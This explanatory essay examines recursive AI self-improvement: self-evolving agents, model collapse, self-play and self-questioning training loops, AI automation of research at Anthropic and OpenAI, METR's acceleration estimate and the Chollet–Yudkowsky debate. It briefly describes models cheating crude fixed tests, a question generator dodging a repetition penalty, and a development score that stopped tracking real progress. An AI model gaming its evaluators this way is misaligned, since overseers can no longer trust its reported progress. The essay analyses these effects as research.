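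The hyperagents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. To test whether such changes helped elsewhere, the researchers had hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviews and robots improve agents for grading mathematical solutions. These evolved hyperagents did significantly better than the original ones, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. This is better evidence of learning to improve than a higher score on a single test, because the skill at making improvements carried over to a new task.

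Even so, people had fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### When the score stops meaning anything

All these agents left the language model itself unchanged. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let AI agents at Amazon work on a language model's *post-training*, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. The model was a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with 30 billion adjustable numbers, and the tasks were logic puzzles from a public competition.

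The system ran four rounds over several weeks without human help. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the training data or method, and an eighth retrained the model without changes to show how much scores varied by chance. Another agent then studied the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. To judge progress, the agents had a development score from the system's own test and a score on the competition's public leaderboard.

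| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness. Its score on these rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, and the development score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the agents tried giving equations less weight in training, the model did worse on them in the development test but no worse on the leaderboard. In the fourth round, the system stopped trying to maximise the development score and looked for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score. It finished eighth among about 4,000 entries, 0.01 points behind the leader.

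Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The change was useful, but people had written rules telling the agents to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and a gap between the two scores as a warning sign, and the agents could not alter those rules. The system followed them intelligently, but it had not worked out for itself which score to trust. Without the leaderboard, nothing would have shown that the third round's record score reflected little real progress.

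A public leaderboard can also mislead once a system uses it to choose its changes, and the gain in the last round was small, at 0.01. Shi and colleagues point out that the result comes from a single run. The process was not recursive in Good's sense, because the newly trained model did not take over the work of improving its successor.

### What people supplied

None of these systems searched without an evaluator or prior knowledge.

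| System | Evaluator | Prior knowledge from people | Where gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | checks that a task is complete; a language model's view of what is interesting | a language model trained on human writing; a simulated world | in Crafter, at 14 of the 15 interesting tasks |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | a scoring program for each problem | a language model; a starting program and the form of the solution | often late in a run, when most changes are fine-tuning |
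| Darwin Gödel Machine | coding tests | a fixed language model; archive rules; written advice on good software | unclear after 80 rounds; faster without self-modification |
| Hyperagents | a fixed test in each field | a fixed language model; a simple first agent; a rule for choosing parents | not established |
| A-Evolve-Training | a development test and a public leaderboard | working training software; rules on which score to trust | from 0.02 to 0.01 per round |

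The Huxley-Gödel Machine relied on the same kinds of guidance as the Darwin Gödel Machine and differed mainly in how it chose parents.

Target information is harder to rule out. Nobody could have told FunSearch where to find a set of 512 points, because nobody knew. But SWE-bench uses problems from public projects, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper says language models have probably seen those problems during training. The model that suggested improvements to the agents also saw the hidden tests for tasks they had failed. The researchers told it to propose only general improvements, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the agents' software. Still, a language model's prior knowledge can include answers as well as general skill, and the two are often hard to separate.

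The wider field also depends on outside tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Results were strongest where a formal check or a test could determine whether an answer was right, and weakest where a model assessed itself. Very few systems rewrote their own definition of "better" without human review.

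## What happens when an AI system learns only from its own output?

Most of the systems in the last section had an outside test that showed which changes were improvements. The sceptical argument is about systems without such a test, and its third premise is that their own output gives them no guidance. This is provably true for the simplest form of self-training.

### Why copying itself teaches a model nothing

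A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the probabilities to fit a body of text. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France 90% of the time and Lyon 10% of the time. It writes out a huge number of answers and then trains on them. If the trained model says "Paris" with probability *x*, its average error in bits per answer is

−0.9 log₂ *x* − 0.1 log₂(1 − *x*).

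The error is 0.469 bits if *x* stays at 0.9, 0.485 if it falls to 0.85 and 0.499 if it rises to 0.95. Training therefore pushes *x* back to 0.9, although 0.95 would be closer to the truth.

The same holds for any model. Let *Q* be its present distribution over texts and *R* any other distribution. The average error of *R* on text drawn from *Q* is

H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*),

where H(*Q*) depends only on how varied the text is, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *R* departs from *Q*. D is zero when *R* equals *Q* and positive otherwise. A model that trains purely to imitate its own output is thus already at the optimum, and imitation gives it no direction in which to improve.

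This is the starting point of the revised version of a sceptical paper by Hector Zenil. The first version, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026), claimed that training on self-generated data leads to self-destruction.

The result applies only to exact imitation, and most self-training changes the output before the model trains on it. If the model above discarded every answer with a probability below 20% before training, it would learn to answer "Paris" every time. The same filter would teach a model that mostly answered "Lyon" to give that answer every time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a 2026 method of this kind, which improved a model's programming by adjusting how its code was sampled and then training it on the samples, without testing whether the code worked. Such methods assume that a model's likelier answers tend to be better, which is prior knowledge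 in the sense used here.

### How repeated copying loses variety

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so each model also inherits the accidents of its predecessor's sample. Let *D* be the chance that two random answers from a model differ, which is 18% in the example. The model writes *N* answers, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. Now draw two answers from the new model. With probability 1/*N*, both go back to the same one of the *N* samples and must agree. Otherwise they go back to two independent answers from the old model, which differ with probability *D*. On average, then,

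*D*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*N*) *D*ₜ.

With 100 samples per generation (*N* = 100), variety falls by 1% each generation, so half is lost after about 69 generations. With a million samples, losing half takes about 693,000 generations. Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once absent, it cannot return.

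Population geneticists use the same formula for genes that make no difference to survival. Copying without selection still changes a population, but the changes are random. In the end only one answer is left, with a 90% chance that it is Paris and a 10% chance that it is Lyon.

Loss of variety doesn't prove that intelligence can't grow in a closed loop, although the first version of Zenil's paper treats it as proof. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has lost all its variety on that question, but it is always correct. The problem with resampling is that chance decides which answer survives.

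### How much outside data is enough

Suppose that at step *t*, starting from *t* = 0, a share αₜ of the training data comes from the outside world and the rest from the model itself. If we ignore sampling accidents, each step multiplies the model's original error by 1 − αₜ. The revised text compares two ways of reducing the outside share:

| Step *t* | Share 1/(*t* + 2) | Original error left | Share 1/(*t* + 2)² | Original error left |
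|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 11% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 6% | 62.5% |
| 98 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The share of outside data shrinks towards zero in both schedules, but the first removes the original error completely and the second leaves half of it. This is because the shares in the first schedule add up to infinity, while those in the second add up to only about 0.64. A system can therefore rely less and less on outside data and still correct its original mistakes, as long as it doesn't cut the share too fast.

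The first version claimed that degeneration is inevitable whenever the outside share approaches zero, whatever the model's design. It extended the claim to groups of models that learn from one another, on the grounds that they would only converge on a shared error. The revised version withdraws two of the original claims as too strong and says that the outcome depends on how quickly the outside share shrinks.

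The first version was right about random error under its assumption that each round of training adds a new error of a fixed typical size. In that case, even the first schedule fails in the long run, because the accumulated variance still grows about a third as fast as it would with no outside data. A system can avoid this by making the new errors smaller, for instance by training on larger samples. So neither version shows that a system must collapse merely because it becomes more independent.

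*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, still cites the stronger claim as an impossibility result. Its own conclusion is more careful. It says that closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed, and that nobody has established how little outside correction is enough.

### Model collapse in the laboratory

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy when generations of models train on their predecessors' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second copy on text that the first had written, and so on for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and the text became less and less coherent. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.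 When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much milder.

In the main experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the old data and added each model's output. This prevented collapse in their experiments with text, images and molecules.

They also explained why, using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after 100 rounds is 100 times the total after the first. If the data accumulate in equal batches, round *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the data so far, and its noise adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round. The total after 100 rounds is then about 1.63 times the error of the first round, and it never exceeds 1.65 times,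 even though the original data's share still shrinks towards zero.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting at all from a larger training set, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). This is compatible with the work on accumulation, which shows that error stays bounded when the old data is kept, not that it keeps falling. Keeping the old data does not make the model better than that data.

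The collapse experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because few developers train a model on its predecessor's output without selecting from it first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls training on self-generated data the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard, and nearly all its examples include some way of choosing what to keep. If a program checks the answers about France and discards "Lyon", one round of training is enough to correct the model. The model still writes all the text, but the check steers training toward correct answers, which imitation alone does not do.

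### Games against itself

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear example of what such a check makes possible. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, with no human games, and learned entirely by playing against itself. Within hours or days, it could beat the strongest programs in all three games.

AlphaZero learned from its own play by using search to improve on it. Before each move, it explored possible continuations, and its neural network then learned to imitate the moves that looked best after this search, which were better than those the network would have chosen alone. The network also learned to predict who would win, and the actual results, determined by the rules, corrected its evaluations of positions. AlphaZero therefore had an evaluator but no target information, since nobody told it what good play looked like.

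Zenil grants the exception for games but argues that it won't extend to language or to reasoning about the physical world, where no perfect judge exists. A judge that is itself a learned model would degrade along with the model it judges, and the model would tend to find ways to cheat a crude fixed test. This is a serious objection to claims that AlphaZero's method works for everything. But an imperfect judge can still be useful, as the weak and incomplete tests used in program evolution show.

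Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out in 2024 what a closed system would need in order to keep learning. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, he argues that it can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- Feedback: the signals it learns from must be informative enough and must agree with what its designers want.
- Coverage: its experience must be broad enough.
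- Capacity: it must have enough room to store what it learns and enough computing power to learn it.

Schaul proposes that language models could meet the first two conditions by playing many "language games", each with its own way of scoring. The conditions are sensible, but calling feedback "aligned" and experience "broad enough" assumes that the hardest problems have been solved. Even in Go, self-play does not guarantee broad enough experience. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had learned mostly from self-play and was stronger than any person. The exploiter won nearly all its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, though human amateurs could beat the exploiter. KataGo's feedback was perfect, but its games against itself had seldom led to such positions.

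### Models that set their own problems

A language model has no single game to play, so researchers have had models invent their own exercises. In Absolute Zero (2025), one model alternates between a proposer, which writes a short program and an input, and a solver, which predicts what the program will print. Running the program gives the right answer. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that the solver often gets wrong, so the exercises should become harder as the solver improves.

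In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied two parts of a loop of this kind. The first was whether a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output twice. The second was whether the solver was rewarded for the correct output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. They repeated the tests in a tiny artificial language in which every program has one unambiguous answer.

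| Filter on problems | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement with itself | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | correct output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | agreement with itself | under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the solver improved almost as much without correct answers as with them. This suggests that much of the improvement came from training bringing out an ability the model already had. Without the filter, even correct feedback didn't help in Python. The proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number, so there was nothing consistent to learn. The tiny language cannot express such programs, and correct feedback prevented collapse there even without a filter.

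When agreement was the only reward and the filter was off, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly within about 200 training steps, but almost none were correct. Giving the proposer access to the true outputs made this collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer then wrote cleaner problems, which are easier to agree on. When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although its test results did not suffer until the filter let through a much larger share. Even with a strict filter, the gains levelled off, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems.

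R-Zero, also from 2025, works without a program to check the answers. A questioner writes math problems, and a solver answers each one several times, with the most common answer treated as correct. The questioner gets the highest score when about half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to show that the problem is suitably difficult. It loses points for problems worded like others in the batch.

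Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with four billion parameters. Its average on seven math tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell, ending 11.6 points below where it started. To find out why, they had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, inspect 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or unclear terms.

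R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and a question with a missing condition can easily produce partial agreement. Fewer than 28% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid. To test whether the faulty questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them faulty, and another on the same set with the faulty ones repaired. The second solver scored 49.9% and the first 46.5%. This is good evidence that faulty questions contributed to the decline, though a three-point difference in one comparison can't account for all of it.

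The questions also became more alike. In round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample. The repetition penalty did not detect this because it compared wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups. A questioner can avoid such a penalty by changing the numbers and phrasing of one exercise, much as the household robot could keep finding new arrangements for the silverware.

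Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, which differs from R-Zero in two main ways:

1. Before self-training begins, the solver learns to reject invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled.
2. An unchanging copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them asks for essentially the same thing. If 10% of the batch is of the same type, a question has a 43% chance of passing. At 30%, the chance is only 6%.

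After ten rounds, R-Quest reached its highest score, 5.75 points above the original model. Learning to reject bad questions had raised the score by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain came from the self-training that followed. However, the system did not learn only from its own output, because it depended on labels from a far stronger model and mixed some of the labeled examples into its training in every round. Its progress was also slowing. The best score in the first five rounds was 51.6%, and the score after the tenth was 51.9%.

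Other systems of this type show a similar pattern, with one possible exception. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information. Their performance peaked after about 50 training steps, and rounds after the second added little or nothing. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that R-Zero's best result did not always come in its last round. It tries to keep the questioner varied by randomly forbidding 15% or 25% of most of its vocabulary. This is a crude way to force new phrasing, and it may not lead to new mathematics. In *MM-Zero* (2026), whose models learn to reason about images, average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. Five rounds are too few to show whether it would avoid R-Zero's later decline.

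In Schaul's terms, R-Zero failed on both feedback and coverage. The two failures made each other worse, because the questioner needed reliable feedback to detect that its questions had become repetitive or meaningless. These experiments used small models. A stronger model would probably write fewer faulty questions, which might postpone the decline, but the reward would still favour questions that the solver answers inconsistently, whether or not they have a correct answer.

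### Marking its own answers

The most common substitute for an outside check is the model's own evaluation of its answers, which can be a vote among them, a confidence score or a written critique. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and is trained to treat the majority answer as correct, the training rewards the mistake and pushes its frequency towards 100%. The same training removes the errors on a question that the model gets right 60% of the time. The average score can therefore rise at first even as the model settles on wrong answers to some questions.

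Chuyi Tan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models that reward themselves. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rewards tied to a model's confidence were systematically too high for mistakes that the model was sure about. The survey calls this the *self-confirming loop*. It also describes vision models that learned to give consistent answers while relying too little on the picture.

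Asking a model to reconsider its answers does not reliably correct them. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models, which were much weaker then, mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse. But when Tony Lee and Percy Liang (2026) had a model check its own solutions and train on those it accepted, it improved at mathematics, science and programming without correct answers, tools or a stronger teacher. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, so a model may have useful knowledge that it applies when checking solutions but not when producing them. Training can transfer that knowledge, but once the model is as good at solving problems as it is at checking solutions, it needs a new source of correction to keep improving.

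A sound evaluator doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Jianzhe Lin (2026) trained models to write code, rewarding them based on whether the code worked. Their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. In the survey's interpretation, the way the training adjusted the model was enough to cause the collapse, even though the reward was accurate.

*The Mirror Loop*, a 2025 study by Bentley DeVilling, had models from three companies criticize and revise their own answers ten times, with no training involved. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. When DeVilling added a single verification step in the third round, the answers began to change more again. His measure tracks how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. The experiment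 therefore shows that a small outside check can interrupt the repetition, but not how much progress one check can support.

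## How much of the direction in AI research do people still supply?

The self-training systems described above were small, and most of them tried to do without people. But at the largest AI companies, researchers give tasks to AI agents, check the results and decide what to try next, so people can supply whatever guidance the agents lack.

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of writing code and running experiments in AI research. People still made most of the judgments about whether results were sound and whether they mattered, and nearly all of the decisions about what to work on, including when to abandon an approach.

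### Carrying out the work

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Code per engineer had grown eightfold, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People may still have decided what the merged code should do, because the 80% figure covers only who wrote it.

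In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

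The agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out cases with unclear outcomes.

All these figures come from the companies, which benefit when their models look capable, and outsiders can seldom check them. For example, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, does not mention this.

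Results on public tests are similar, at least for tasks with an automatic score. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues also list a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. In such projects, people choose the score and the agents try to raise it, much as in AlphaEvolve.

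### Judging the results

When agents write code faster than people can read it, reading becomes the slow part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

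1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast.

Suppose coding takes 60% of the time and agents make it eight times as fast. The whole process then becomes only 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the whole process would be only 2.5 times as fast.

AI systems could relieve this constraint if they were good judges of research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this, among other things, by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded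 the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators on the project had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing nearly impenetrable. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

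The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but rejected the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or hand-picked datasets. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents failed to judge which criticisms of their work mattered most. Each agent could send its draft to another AI system for review, and these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found most damaging, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may therefore be better at recognising good research than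 agents are at producing it, in which case the reviews could be used as a training signal. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date. How much it matters for AI progress depends on how much of the work at leading companies is answering open-ended questions and how much is raising a known score, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the split.

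Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has claimed more success with complete papers. Its system AI Scientist-v2 chose experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. Three of its papers entered blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do. Kirgis and colleagues think that such reviews are weak evidence. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Sakana disclosed all three submissions, but one workshop acceptance is still a low bar for a system meant to do research on its own.

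### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to do through communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. This measure probably understates the agents' influence because it counts words, and a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence.

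Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, it compared the step a model proposed with the one the human researcher chose. The best model's choice was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a gain in judgement, but a person had already chosen the problem and brought the work to that point. Anthropic still counted choosing important problems and recognising dead ends as human strengths.

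In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This figure, from its R&D Automation Index, is an imperfect measure of who directs the research, because "leading" includes work done under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is a bold forecast from half a year of figures, especially since the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

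### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has made the most thorough outside assessment of whether this help speeds up AI progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

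METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores on this scale rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives the results of METR's alternative calculations:

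| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Benchmark growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The figure of 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. According to thezvi, an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included the latest of these. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to tasks with a clear score and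 not extend to "messy" ones. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR calls uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

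Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find such gains hard to estimate. But even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the overall pace may only have doubled. By Amdahl's law, if agents made 55% of the process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would run about twice as fast.

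Most of the help came from agents assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. If the estimate is right, progress doubled while people still set the direction.

### Has AI doubled the pace by itself?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more.

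The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because METR's twofold figure covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's covers only the part due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. This estimate is rough because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, and the causes may multiply each other's effects.

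The difference still matters because Anthropic uses a threshold of twofold AI-driven acceleration as an early warning. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Because the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, it makes little sense to find an estimate of 1.97 more reassuring than one of 2.

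Readers cannot settle the matter for themselves because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR at least has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it says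 its own team disagreed about the evidence.

### Would the process sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so a single doubling of the pace would not be enough. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It models how AI may speed up AI research and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

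In a simplified case, AI agents do all the research, and each doubling of their efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same computers. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If it takes 1.5 times as much work, twice as many agents will finish it in 0.75 times as long. A first doubling in 12 months would then lead to a second in 9 and a third in just under 7, and efficiency would grow without limit within four years. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, the times would be 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling of the work each time, which is the same condition that Chalmers expressed as a proportionality between intelligence and the ability to design it.

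Real research also needs computers for experiments, and doubling the number of agents doesn't double the number of computers. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

The simplified case also leaves out people. If judging results and choosing problems took a fifth of the original time, and people kept doing both at the same speed, research could become at most five times as fast, however many agents did the rest. A company could remove that limit by letting AI systems judge results and choose problems too, but its progress would then depend on how well they did it.

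## Do the limits on unguided search rule out self-improvement to superintelligence?

If AI systems took over judging results and choosing problems, they would come close to the self-contained system that sceptics have in mind. Some sceptics hold that a mathematical limit would prevent such a system from ever reaching superintelligence, however well people built it.

### Is every intelligence specialised?

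François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published an essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.
2. Every intelligence is therefore specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
3. Even a human mind works only in the kind of body and culture that it developed to fit.
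4. So a machine cannot make itself arbitrarily intelligent by improving its own brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the first premise is true but irrelevant, because our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) His example is a program that predicts coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule named after Laplace puts the chance of another head at

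(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2),

so four heads in a row raise it to 5/6. Averaged over all possible sequences, this rule does no better than always answering 50%. But its losses are small and its gains can be large. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, the rule's total error is about 5 bits higher than that of the fixed answer. If the coin lands heads 730 times, the error is about 154 bits lower. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, which Laplace's rule cannot represent.

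A superintelligence would likewise only need to work well in a world with regularities like ours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called Chollet's use of the theorem "not a promising sign". Chollet's third premise, that nobody can solve problems independently of an environment, is better, and Yudkowsky agrees with it. But he adds that people at a control panel could learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the whole human tradition of Go after three days of self-play. AlphaGo Zero had perfect rules to learn from, so its success doesn't show that a machine could learn everything through self-play. Chollet gives good reason to think that a self-improving system needs something outside itself to learn from, but that requirement doesn't set an upper limit on its intelligence.

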